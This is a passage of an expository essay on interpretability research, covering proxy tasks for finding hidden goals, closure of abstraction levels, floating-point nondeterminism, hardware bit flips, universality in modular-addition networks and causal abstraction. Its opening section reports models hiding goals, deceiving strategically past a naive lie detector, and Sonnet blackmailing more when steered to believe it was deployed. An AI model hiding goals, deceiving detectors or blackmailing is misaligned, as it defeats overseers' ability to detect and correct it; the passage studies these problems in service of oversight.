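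Proportionality can help choose a level only when there is an effect to explain. A model that hides a goal may show no unusual behaviour, so nobody has a reason to ask about the goal. Sonnet's perfect score was itself suspicious, but a model that misbehaved occasionally in tests, at about the rate its developers expected, might not have attracted attention.

The DeepMind team turns the search for hidden goals into a proxy task, in which one group of researchers trains a goal into a model and another group, which doesn't know the goal, tries to discover it. The team considers an existing study of this kind valuable but imperfect. The investigators had a data set that included some of the obviously suspicious documents used to train the model, so some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated search through the documents. In practice, investigators may have no such documents and may not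 know that there is anything to find.

A proxy can also mislead once researchers optimise for it. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test made of such admissions but fail on a model that deceives strategically. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review, calls this the main risk of the approach. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* is more critical and objects to judging interpretability by its success on a metric that researchers chose in advance.

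One reader argues in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could not have said beforehand what their theories would be good for. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small, practical steps. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity but thinks too many already do. It advises those who do to stop after about two weeks and look for a task that could confirm their findings.

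The DeepMind team's main example supports the critics to some extent. The work on Sonnet began when someone at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. When steered this way, the model blackmailed more often. The researchers had not set out to raise the blackmail rate, and the DeepMind team says it would have been a mistake to try.

While using SAEs to study why models invent facts, researchers working with the DeepMind team also unexpectedly found features that seemed to be active only for people and things the model had some information about. Steering with these features could make a model invent facts about something unfamiliar, or say that it didn't know the answer to an easy question. The DeepMind team still recommends SAEs for finding the unexpected, and simpler methods once researchers know what they are looking for. But an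 investigator with no particular suspicion still has to choose whether to search a model's neurons, features or answers, and doesn't yet have a question to guide that choice.

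## Does a trained network have self-contained levels, as a processor does?

A programmer whose 6502 program gives a wrong answer looks for the mistake among the instructions and hardly ever has to think about transistors. The instructions form a self-contained level, so a programmer can predict and control what happens there using only that level's own variables. If features or character traits formed such a level in a language model, an investigator could safely ignore the levels below. If they don't, explanations based on them will sometimes fail because of details they leave out.

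### Three kinds of closure

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) defines self-contained levels mathematically. Its first example is a computer that runs the command c = a + b. The value of c depends on the values of a and b, but not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors.

Let $X$ be the complete state of a system, and let $Z = f(X)$ be a higher-level description that leaves out some detail. Rosas and colleagues distinguish three ways such a level can be closed, or self-contained.

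| Closure | Condition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | Knowing the finer detail does not improve predictions of the level's future | Someone who knows a and b learns nothing more about c from the electrons' spins |
| Causal | Every difference that matters to the level's future is visible at that level | Someone who sets a and b has all the control over c that is possible |
| Computational | Merging states of the simplest machine that reproduces the detailed system gives the simplest machine for the level | The many electrical states that store a = 3 act as one state |

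Informational closure has a compact formula:

$$I(Z_{\text{past}};\ Z_{\text{future}}) = I(X_{\text{past}};\ Z_{\text{future}})$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The two sides are equal when the level's own past predicts its future as well as the complete past does.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent, even though predicting something is usually easier than controlling it. The result guarantees control only if $X$ includes everything relevant, because a hidden cause could make predictions succeed and interventions fail. When $Z$ depends only on the present state, both kinds of closure also imply computational closure, but computational closure does not imply either of them. A level can be computationally closed under a system's usual conditions and stop being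 so when something disturbs the system.

### Four states in two groups

Suppose a system is always in one of four states, and someone groups states 1 and 2 as A and states 3 and 4 as B. If states 1 and 2 each have a 30% chance of moving to B at the next step, knowing which of them the system is in doesn't improve the prediction. If states 3 and 4 also have equal chances of moving to A, the two groups form a self-contained level, even though nobody can say for certain when the system will leave A.

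Now suppose the chance of moving to B is 10% from state 1 and 50% from state 2. If the two states are equally likely, an observer who sees only "A" has to predict 30%, which is wrong for both states. Knowing the exact state would add, on average, about 0.15 bits of information about whether the system moves to B. Someone who can put the system into A but can't choose the state also can't choose which of the two chances applies.

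The observer also has to track how long the system has been in A, because knowing the current group is no longer enough to predict the next one. If the system never switches between states 1 and 2, the chance of leaving A falls to 24% after one step spent there and to 10% after ten, because by then the system is almost certainly in state 1.

Self-contained levels can exist without a designer. Rosas and colleagues give the example of a simple model of gas in two connected chambers. At each step, the model picks a molecule at random and moves it to the other chamber with a fixed probability. With 40 molecules, 30 of them on the left, and a probability of one half, the left chamber has a 37.5% chance of losing a molecule and a 12.5% chance of gaining one. These chances are the same whichever 30 molecules are on the left, so the number of molecules on the left is a self-contained level.

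*Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) ties such levels to symmetries. In the gas, swapping two molecules doesn't change the count or how it later evolves. Neurons in a trained network are not interchangeable in this way because each has its own weights, and counting the active ones would lose most of what matters.

### Closure is not enough

McKenzie (2025), in the review *Emergence*, considers a level well defined if it has closure. But some closed levels are useless, such as the description "the model outputs text", which never changes, so finer detail can't improve predictions of it. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) objects to tests of closure because a level can be fully consistent with the one below and still add nothing to an account of what causes what. Rosas and colleagues detect the simplest such cases by checking whether the level's machine has only one state,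 as it does when the description never changes.

In a language model, the text itself is a less trivial self-contained level. The model calculates its activations from the text, so someone who has the text and the weights gains nothing from a record of the activations. This level hardly helps explain the model, because the obvious way to predict the next token from the text is to run the model. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) therefore also treats compression as a criterion, meaning that a higher level should have a shorter description than the full system and still predict what happens.

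### A circuit that nobody designed

Chips have short, self-contained descriptions because designers keep their levels separate, using measures such as noise margins and a clock. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, describes how designers break a system into parts they can understand, restrict how the parts interact, and then do the same at the next level up. They have to, because nobody could work with equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once.

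Training changes the weights in whatever way lowers the loss, whether or not the result divides into self-contained levels. Much of the dispute over the chip comparison is about whether such levels appear anyway, as they do in the gas.

Thompson's experiment produced a circuit by search instead of by design. It used a reconfigurable chip, on which software can set what each small logic cell does and which neighbours it takes input from. Thompson used 100 cells, configured by 1,800 bits. The circuit had to distinguish two tones, which repeated 1,000 and 10,000 times a second, by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, tens of thousands of times faster than even the quicker tone repeats, and the circuit had no clock to measure time.

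A program started with 50 random configurations, loaded each one onto the real chip and scored its output. It then produced the next 50 by combining and slightly changing the better ones. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit switched cleanly between the two voltages.

Thompson then fixed the outputs of individual cells at a constant value to see which ones mattered. Most did not, but some of those that did had no connected path to the circuit's output, so a diagram of the logic gates would have shown them as useless. Fixing one of them badly damaged the circuit, although no other cell used its result. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields.

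The circuit also depended on its surroundings, whereas a circuit designed by an engineer should work on any chip of the same type. It had evolved at about 31°C and made errors at 23.5°C and 43°C. When Thompson loaded it onto another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance there.

Because the program scored the physical chip, it could keep any physical effect that improved the score. Ordinary neural network training instead uses backpropagation, which calculates how each weight affects the loss as if the computer's arithmetic were exact. A trained network should therefore depend less on its hardware than Thompson's circuit did. Within the network, however, training is more like Thompson's search, because any interaction between neurons that lowers the loss can survive.

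### A network that computes with rounding errors

A network needs nonlinearities because, mathematically, its layers would otherwise be equivalent to a single layer. Multiplying an input by the weights $W_1$ and then by $W_2$ has the same effect as multiplying it once by $W_2W_1$. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) shows that this equivalence is not exact on a real computer.

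In the 32-bit number format that the study used, the smallest normal number above zero is about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$. Call it $m$. The software replaced anything closer to zero with zero itself. Adding $2.5m$, $-1.6m$ and $m$ should give $1.9m$, but the computer's answer depends on where it starts:

$$(2.5m - 1.6m) + m \to 0 + m = m, \qquad 2.5m + (-1.6m + m) \to 2.5m + 0 = 2.5m$$

OpenAI built a network from linear layers alone and scaled its activations down to this range. Backpropagation takes no account of the rounding, so it could not train the network to use it. Evolution strategies could, because they estimate how to improve the weights by trying small changes and measuring the results. In a test, the network recognised 92% of handwritten digits when trained with backpropagation and 96.7% when trained with evolution strategies.

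Someone who explained this network only by its neurons and weights would wrongly conclude that it could do no more than a single layer. An explanation of its success has to include the rounding. But producing this network took deliberately tiny numbers and an unusual training method, so it shows that the arithmetic can matter, not that it usually does.

### A pattern that precision did not explain

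In another case, researchers suspected the computer's arithmetic but found a different cause. No single dimension of a transformer's residual stream should be special, because rotating the stream and the weights that use it doesn't change the output. Yet in large models, a few dimensions hold values up to 20 times as large as those in any other. One suggested reason was that computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large features in their own dimensions.

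In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this on a model with 200 million weights. They first adjusted its normalisation step so that a rotation should make no difference apart from rounding. When they applied a random rotation to the trained model, its loss barely changed.

They then trained new models with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, but they should have done worse if they needed special positions for precision. When every layer used the same rotation, the extreme values disappeared from the stream and reappeared in the coordinates the layers used for their calculations.

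Elhage and colleagues provisionally blamed Adam, a common optimiser (the procedure that uses the results of backpropagation to change the weights). Adam scales the change to each weight separately, so it treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus later trained the same small model with Adam and with a simpler optimiser that treats all directions alike. They measured how far a few extreme values stood out from the rest, on a scale where a bell curve scores 0. The score passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with the simpler optimiser, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

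The special positions were a side effect of how the network was trained. Neither its neurons nor its arithmetic needed them, so the explanation was not at any level of the finished network.

### Why the same prompt can get different answers

A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it always outputs the token with the highest probability. The numerical reason is that the result of an addition can depend on the order of its terms. If a computer adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts $10^{20}$ from $10^{20}$ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

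Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces most of the variation in the order to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. The same batch gives the same result every time, but a user can't control how many other people are using the server. Many people had assumed that the order varied because the cores of a graphics processor finish their work at unpredictable times.

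Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the team changed the software so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were the same.

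Small differences can add up in models that write a long chain of thought. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a reasoning model with seven billion weights on maths competition problems, using 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across these set-ups with a common 16-bit number format, but did not vary with 32-bit arithmetic.

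Rounding can change which token a model ranks first when two tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared 32,640 predictions from a small Qwen model when each input was run alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases. In all 62, the scores of the top two tokens differed by less than 0.05, and no top token changed when the model used 32-bit numbers.

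Choosing a token therefore works a little like a logic gate, because it discards small errors whenever one token is clearly ahead. But nothing keeps a model's top two scores apart in the way that chip designers keep voltages out of the forbidden zone. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to create a gap by penalising close scores during training. On school maths problems, the share of answers that changed with the batch fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, while accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The penalty made narrow gaps rarer but did not rule them out, so it gave no guarantee like the one in a chip's data sheet.

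Whether an explanation needs the arithmetic depends on what we want to predict. The two nearly equal scores are enough to explain why the model could have given either answer, but explaining why one particular answer said "New York City" requires knowing how busy the server was. Like the group with a 30% chance of changing, a model can have a level that is self-contained for predicting probabilities even if no one can use it to predict every token.

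### When the hardware fails

Rounding affects the last digits of a number, but a hardware fault can change any of its bits. Cosmic particles and ageing silicon occasionally flip a bit, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. In the 16-bit format that many models use, one bit stores the sign, eight store the exponent, which sets the number's size, and seven store its digits. Flipping the last digit bit of 0.5 changes it to about 0.504, while flipping the top exponent bit changes it to about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$.

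*RangeGuard* (2026) reports the effect of random bit flips in the weights and activations of language models. When the flips affected exponent bits, the model's accuracy collapsed in one trial in 100 even at an average of only 0.15 flips per trial, so a single flip could be enough. Flips in the sign and digit bits had no significant effect until they were about ten million times as frequent. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) found a similar pattern in 32-bit numbers. In GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, flipping the top exponent bit silently corrupted the output in up to 24% of trials, about 27 and 96 times as often, respectively, as flipping a low-order bit.

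Networks can tolerate some of this damage. A wrong sign often disappears in later nonlinear and normalisation steps. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected faults into three open models and found that early layers could correct some errors. Faults did more harm when they occurred while the model was reading the prompt or producing its first token.

None of this distinguishes networks from other software. One stuck transistor made the 6502's adder output 13 instead of 9, yet engineers still regard addition as a self-contained level of a working chip. The levels can fail to stay separate even in chips that pass their tests. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google found a few processor cores per several thousand machines that occasionally gave wrong results without warning.

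Similar faults can affect a model during training. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) studied machines with real defects. In pretraining, the loss stayed close to that on a healthy machine, but the weights drifted away from those a healthy machine produced. In fine-tuning, most models turned out much the same as those trained on healthy machines, but on some defective machines the loss suddenly jumped, in some cases ruining the weights completely. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) also found that a normal-looking loss can hide corruption. Someone watching only the loss could usually have ignored the hardware safely, but would have had no warning of the exceptions.

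### Features, circuits and characters

At least one kind of neural network has a self-contained level above its neurons. A Hopfield network stores patterns, and its neurons switch on or off until their joint state resembles one of them. Rosas and colleagues describe its state by its overlap with each stored pattern:

$$Z^\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i^\mu X_i$$

Here $X_i$ is 1 if neuron $i$ is on and −1 if it is off, $p_i^\mu$ is its value in pattern $\mu$, and $n$ is the number of neurons. If 80 of 100 neurons match a pattern, the overlap is $(80 - 20)/100 = 0.6$, whichever 80 they are. The total input to neuron $j$ turns out to depend only on the overlaps:

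$$h_j = \sum_\mu p_j^\mu Z^\mu$$

The overlaps therefore determine how likely each neuron is to be on at the next step, so we can predict future overlaps just as accurately from the current overlaps as from the full list of neurons. A self-contained account of this network can include the statement "It is recalling pattern 3."

This works because a formula sets the weights from the stored patterns. Nobody has such a formula for the weights of a trained language model. Rosas and colleagues apply their theory to simple models, such as the gas and the Hopfield network, and say it is hard to apply to data from large systems. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence*, almost all discussions of emergence in language models leave out the central argument, that a higher-level description must make the finer detail unnecessary.

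To test this directly, researchers would collect many cases in which a model has the same active features but different underlying activations, then check whether its later features and answers differ. They would also have to intervene on the features, because a level can seem self-contained on ordinary text but stop being so when something disturbs it. Experiments with other aims provide some indirect evidence.

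Ameisen and colleagues came closest to testing this for features when they built a copy of an 18-layer model from a transcoder's features. Without corrections, the copy often chose a different next token from the original, and its responses to a disturbance drifted further from the original's with every layer. A chip's gates would have removed small differences along the way. These features were therefore not a self-contained level, but a better set might be, since some of the detail may be missing because of flaws in the transcoder.

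The evidence from neurons is more encouraging, because the model Tigges and colleagues tested predicted text almost as well without its weak activations. But this result is an average over ordinary text, so it is weak evidence about rare cases.

In one successful test of control over the circuit for state capitals, swapping in California features made Haiku answer "Sacramento". But swapping in places that were not US states sometimes required a stronger intervention, so the effect depended on more than the label "place". Describing Chinchilla's attention heads by list position was similarly incomplete, since the description explained less once the answer letters were random.

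The most telling evidence about character comes from two models that Wang and colleagues made by retraining a malicious GPT-4o, one on secure code and the other on good health advice. A description of character would group them together, although the one retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code. Like states 1 and 2 in the second example, the two models looked alike at the higher level but differed in what was likely to happen next. Their character might be enough to predict whether they would recommend robbing a bank, but someone who wanted to use their code would need to know how they had been retrained.

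## At which level do separately trained networks agree?

All 6502 chips share one design, so an explanation of one chip holds for the rest. Each training run of a neural network, however, starts from random weights and ends with different ones, even when the task and data are the same, so an explanation of one network may have to be worked out again for the next. An explanation that holds for every network trained on a task also covers networks nobody has examined.

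Universality is the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks arrive at similar features and circuits. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argue in *A Toy Model of Universality* that if the hypothesis is true, researchers can study small networks and apply the lessons to large ones. Otherwise, they should put more effort into automated tools that examine each large model directly. The best-studied test case is addition modulo a number, usually a prime.

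### Addition on a circle

Adding two numbers modulo 7 means dividing their sum by 7 and keeping the remainder. For example, 5 + 4 is 9, which leaves 2. People add modulo 12 when they work out that three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised these pairs but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to place the numbers on a circle and add their angles.

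Modulo 7, neighbouring numbers are 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7 degrees. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, so it can't simply add the angles. It has to combine the cosines and sines using trigonometric identities:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y = (-0.22)(-0.90) - (-0.97)(-0.43) \approx -0.22$$

$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y = (-0.97)(-0.90) + (-0.22)(-0.43) \approx 0.97$$

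These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, which is where 2 lies on the circle. The network then scores every possible answer $c$ by how close it is to that angle:

$$\text{score}(c) = \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{7}(a + b - c)\right)$$

Here $k$ is the frequency, which is how many times the numbers from 0 to 6 wind around the circle. The example above used $k = 1$. A network can use several frequencies and add up their scores.

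| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | **1** | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | **1** | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | **2** | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The right answer leads by 0.38 with frequency 1 alone and by 1.60 with both frequencies. The extra frequencies matter more when the modulus is larger. Modulo 113, the right answer would lead by only about 0.0015 with frequency 1 alone.

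The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used five frequencies. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in its output scores, and the loss fell when they replaced the real scores with this sum. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. But Nanda and colleagues had not explained how the MLP neurons produced what this method required, as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out.

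### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. The standard kind used the method above, which they called the clock. They made a small change to the other kind, fixing its attention so that it no longer depended on the input, and it learned a different method.

The clock has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention can do. With fixed attention, the network averages the two points instead. For 5 and 4 modulo 7, the midpoint lies at 231.4 degrees, and doubling it gives 102.9 degrees again. The later steps need only absolute values, which neurons that replace negative values with zero can easily build. The researchers called this method the pizza because it uses points inside the circle, which they divided into slices.

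The midpoint is close to the centre when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, so the pizza's scores shrink:

$$\text{pizza score}(c) = \left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{7}\right| \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{7}(a + b - c)\right)$$

| Sum modulo 7 | Clock's score for the answer 2 | Pizza's score for the answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 + 4 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 6 + 3 | 1 | 0.22 |

This difference was the researchers' main evidence. In the network with fixed attention, the score for the right answer depended strongly on how far apart the two numbers were. When they isolated single frequencies, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the output scores and the clock formula for about 75%. Several circles together made up for the network's weak spots. It got 33% of the sums right with one circle and 91% with three.

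Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others used more complicated methods. Changing the width of the network or the strength of its attention could cause an abrupt switch between the clock and pizza algorithms. If networks solve even a task this simple in different ways, it seems unlikely that we will find one circuit that all language models share.

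### Two explanations for one kind of network

Addition modulo a number is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another is the set of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. A network can learn to take two of these rearrangements as input and output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

Chughtai and colleagues explained such networks by representation theory, which replaces each operation $a$ with a matrix $\rho(a)$ so that multiplying matrices matches combining operations. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer $c$ by

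$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

The trace, written tr, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. It is highest for the right answer because the product is then the identity matrix, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, so the trigonometric method is a special case.

In the main network, two kinds of matrix accounted for almost all of the input weights and 85% of the variation in the output scores. The neurons' activity also contained the entries of the product matrix. Removing the entries for the more important kind raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the entries for the two separate inputs did not raise the loss.

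Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found that most neurons gave almost the same response to all rearrangements in certain sets, called cosets. One such set contains the 24 rearrangements that put object 5 first. A typical neuron receives one number from each input, and the two numbers cancel when the combined rearrangement belongs to the neuron's set. The combined rearrangement can be identified from the sets it belongs to.

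Their evidence came from 128 networks trained on five objects. In 126 of them, removing the neurons that did not fit the pattern left accuracy unchanged. Reversing the sign of one input to the neurons reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing both did no harm, as expected if the network relies on two numbers cancelling. The networks improved when the researchers replaced the usual nonlinearity with an absolute value, which the matrix account gave no reason to expect. The researchers found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number, and argued that cosets explained most of the earlier evidence equally well.

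Both teams were right about the neurons. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks on the same task and found both patterns in all of them. The earlier accounts lacked a precise description of how the neurons work together. In the new account, the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors, such as five evenly spaced points. This explains why the neurons reflect both matrices and cosets.

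Wu and colleagues then tried to use each explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the networks, as Gross and colleagues had done for networks that pick the largest number. Proofs based on the coset account guaranteed no accuracy for any network. Proofs based on the new account guaranteed nearly 100% accuracy for about half the networks and none for the rest, many of which deviated from the account in ways the researchers could identify. Wu and colleagues also repeated the coset team's interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe. The results again appeared to support cosets, so the interventions were weaker evidence for that account than they had seemed.

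### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed that clocks, pizzas and ordinary MLPs all follow one strategy, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem is a way to find a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that fit the first remainder are 3, 10, 17 and so on, the numbers that fit the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

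This works because 91 is 7 times 13. A prime such as 7 or 113 can't be split this way, but frequencies can give approximate clues. In the 5 + 4 example, the score with frequency 1 is positive for 1, 2 and 3, and the score with frequency 2 is positive for 2, 5 and 6. Only 2 is in both sets. The researchers call such sets approximate cosets because their members are close together on the circle for that frequency, even if they don't share an exact remainder.

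To test the idea, they fitted waves to the total input of each neuron in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, including the clock and pizza designs. In the first layer, the input to nearly every neuron was close to the sum of two waves with the same frequency, one for each number. Replacing the neurons with these waves usually preserved the network's accuracy. Later layers of the transformers also contained waves that depended on the sum $a + b$.

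They also proved that, if neurons behave like this, a network can clearly separate the right answer from the wrong ones using a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus. In their trained networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus, whether or not the modulus was prime. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that gave exact cosets.

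McCracken and colleagues think earlier researchers disagreed because they compared networks at the wrong level. Those researchers used "algorithm" for what a circuit does with one frequency or one kind of matrix, and circuits can differ at that level. McCracken and colleagues use the word for the whole network's strategy. Similarly, programmers can write the same search procedure with different data structures. The team places the shared strategy at Marr's computational level, although a method for finding an answer would fit better at the algorithmic level.

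The same group later argued in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) that the circuits differ less than they had seemed to. They sorted neurons by frequency and plotted the joint activity of each set. In the first layer, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation in both a clock and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and the points formed the same disc. Comparisons across hundreds of newly trained networks gave nearly the same result for both designs. The team concludes that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. An MLP that receives the two numbers separately formed a doughnut instead, which becomes the disc when flattened.

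### What theorists added in 2026

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why individual neurons vary. They trained a two-layer network with 512 neurons to add modulo 23. Each neuron begins with a random mixture of frequencies, and during training one comes to dominate: the frequency that starts out strongest and whose input and output waves are best aligned. A single neuron gives a noisy answer, but neurons with the same frequency peak at evenly spread points, so their errors cancel when the network adds their outputs.

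A second paper from the same team, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), extends part of this to every finite group. It proves that each neuron settles on one irreducible representation, the mathematical term for the basic kinds of matrix that Chughtai and colleagues describe. The proof covers a simplified two-layer network that squares its neurons' inputs and trains on every possible pair.

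This gives the matrix account a firmer basis at the level of single neurons, whereas McCracken and colleagues conjecture that the universal structure is approximate cosets. They tested only modular addition and relied on the coset study for rearrangements, so the conjecture remains open for most groups. The Chinese remainder account has not replaced the older one either. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still describe the learned algorithm as trigonometric identities. The circle is less controversial, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that found it.

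### Agreement at a higher level

These results favour higher-level accounts. Chance decides which frequency a neuron learns, so knowing the role of every neuron in one network would reveal little about the neurons in another. Chughtai and colleagues had already seen the effect of chance in 50 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks learned different kinds and numbers of matrices. The team considered this evidence for weak universality, in which networks share general principles, and against strong universality, in which they share the same features and circuits.

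Agreement becomes easier to find as an account leaves out more detail. All networks that solve the task output 2 for 5 + 4 modulo 7, but this doesn't explain how they compute it. The Chinese remainder account is more informative because it makes a prediction that could have proved wrong, about how the number of frequencies grows. It still leaves out details that matter for some questions. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the pizza network, its accuracy fell to zero for pairs of numbers a certain distance apart. The pizza formula predicted this, but the general strategy of combining clues does not.

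McCracken and colleagues also had to study the neurons to find the shared strategy. They first expected networks to use the exact theorem whenever the modulus had suitable factors. They dropped this idea when they saw that neurons behaved alike whether or not their frequencies fitted the theorem. Someone who started from the strategy and ignored the neurons would probably have kept the wrong version.

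The task is also small enough that researchers can check all 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113. Mathematicians had worked out the theory of groups long before anyone trained a network on them, but researchers have no comparable theory for deciding which structures to look for in a model that writes essays.

### Agreement between language models

Separately trained language models agree little at the level of single neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five versions of GPT-2 trained from different random weights. Only 1 to 5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in another version.

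Features agree better, at least in small models. Bricken and colleagues found that the features their sparse autoencoders learned from different transformers were mostly similar, and more like each other than like the neurons of their own model. In larger models, researchers found villain features in GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen. But they searched Llama and Qwen for these features because of the GPT-4o result, so this doesn't show that most features have counterparts in other models.

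McCracken and colleagues cite evidence that the whole representations of vision and language models become more alike as the models grow. Researchers typically make such comparisons by checking whether two models represent the same items as similar. Two models could both represent Dallas as closer to Houston than to Oakland and still use this information in different ways.

The evidence on circuits is mixed. Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku both appear to identify Texas first and then Austin, but most Qwen models rely on a different kind of layer from Llama 3.1 8B to recall facts. A researcher moving from Llama to Qwen could look for the same two steps, but might have to look in a different part of the network.

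## Is a higher-level account true of the network or read into it?

A researcher who searches Qwen for the two steps found in Llama, first the state and then its capital, can choose which neurons or directions count as "the state". With enough choices, something will probably fit. Researchers therefore need a test that rules out accounts that fit only because of those choices. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) offers one and proposes it as a foundation for the whole field.

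### Intervene first or translate first

Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed model, such as a network with all its activations, and a simple one with a few variables. A map $\tau$ translates each state of the network into values of those variables. The simple account is a causal abstraction of the network if

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{run}(N_i)\big) = \mathrm{run}\big(A_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

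Here $N_i$ is the network after an intervention $i$, and $A_{\omega(i)}$ is the account after the matching intervention. The left side is the result of changing the network, running it and translating what comes out. The right side is the result of making the matching change in the account and running that instead. The two results must be the same.

Assembly code passes this test on a working chip. If an engineer forces the wires of the 6502's accumulator to 0110, which stands for 6, and the chip adds 3, the wires end up at 1001. That stands for 9, the same result a programmer gets by setting the accumulator to 6 and adding 3. Causal abstraction tests a particular account of the steps, whereas closure concerns only whether a level needs finer detail.

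### Swapping an intermediate result

If a network adds three numbers, someone might claim that it first computes $S = a + b$ and then adds $c$. To test this, a researcher can run the network on (4, 5, 6), copy the activations that supposedly hold $S$, and insert them while the network runs on (1, 2, 3). If the claim is right, $S$ is now 9 and $c$ is still 3, so the network should output 12 instead of 6. This test is called an interchange intervention. Researchers ran the same kind of test on Claude 3.5 Haiku when they replaced its Texas features with those for California.

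An output of 12 wouldn't settle the matter, however. If the copied activations actually hold $b + c$, they bring in 11, the network adds $a = 1$, and the output is again 12. Copying from a run on (4, 5, 9) separates the two possibilities:

| What the copied activations hold | Output after copying from (4, 5, 6) | Output after copying from (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 12 | 12 |
| $b + c$ | 12 | 15 |
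| $a + b + c$ | 15 | 18 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore run many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

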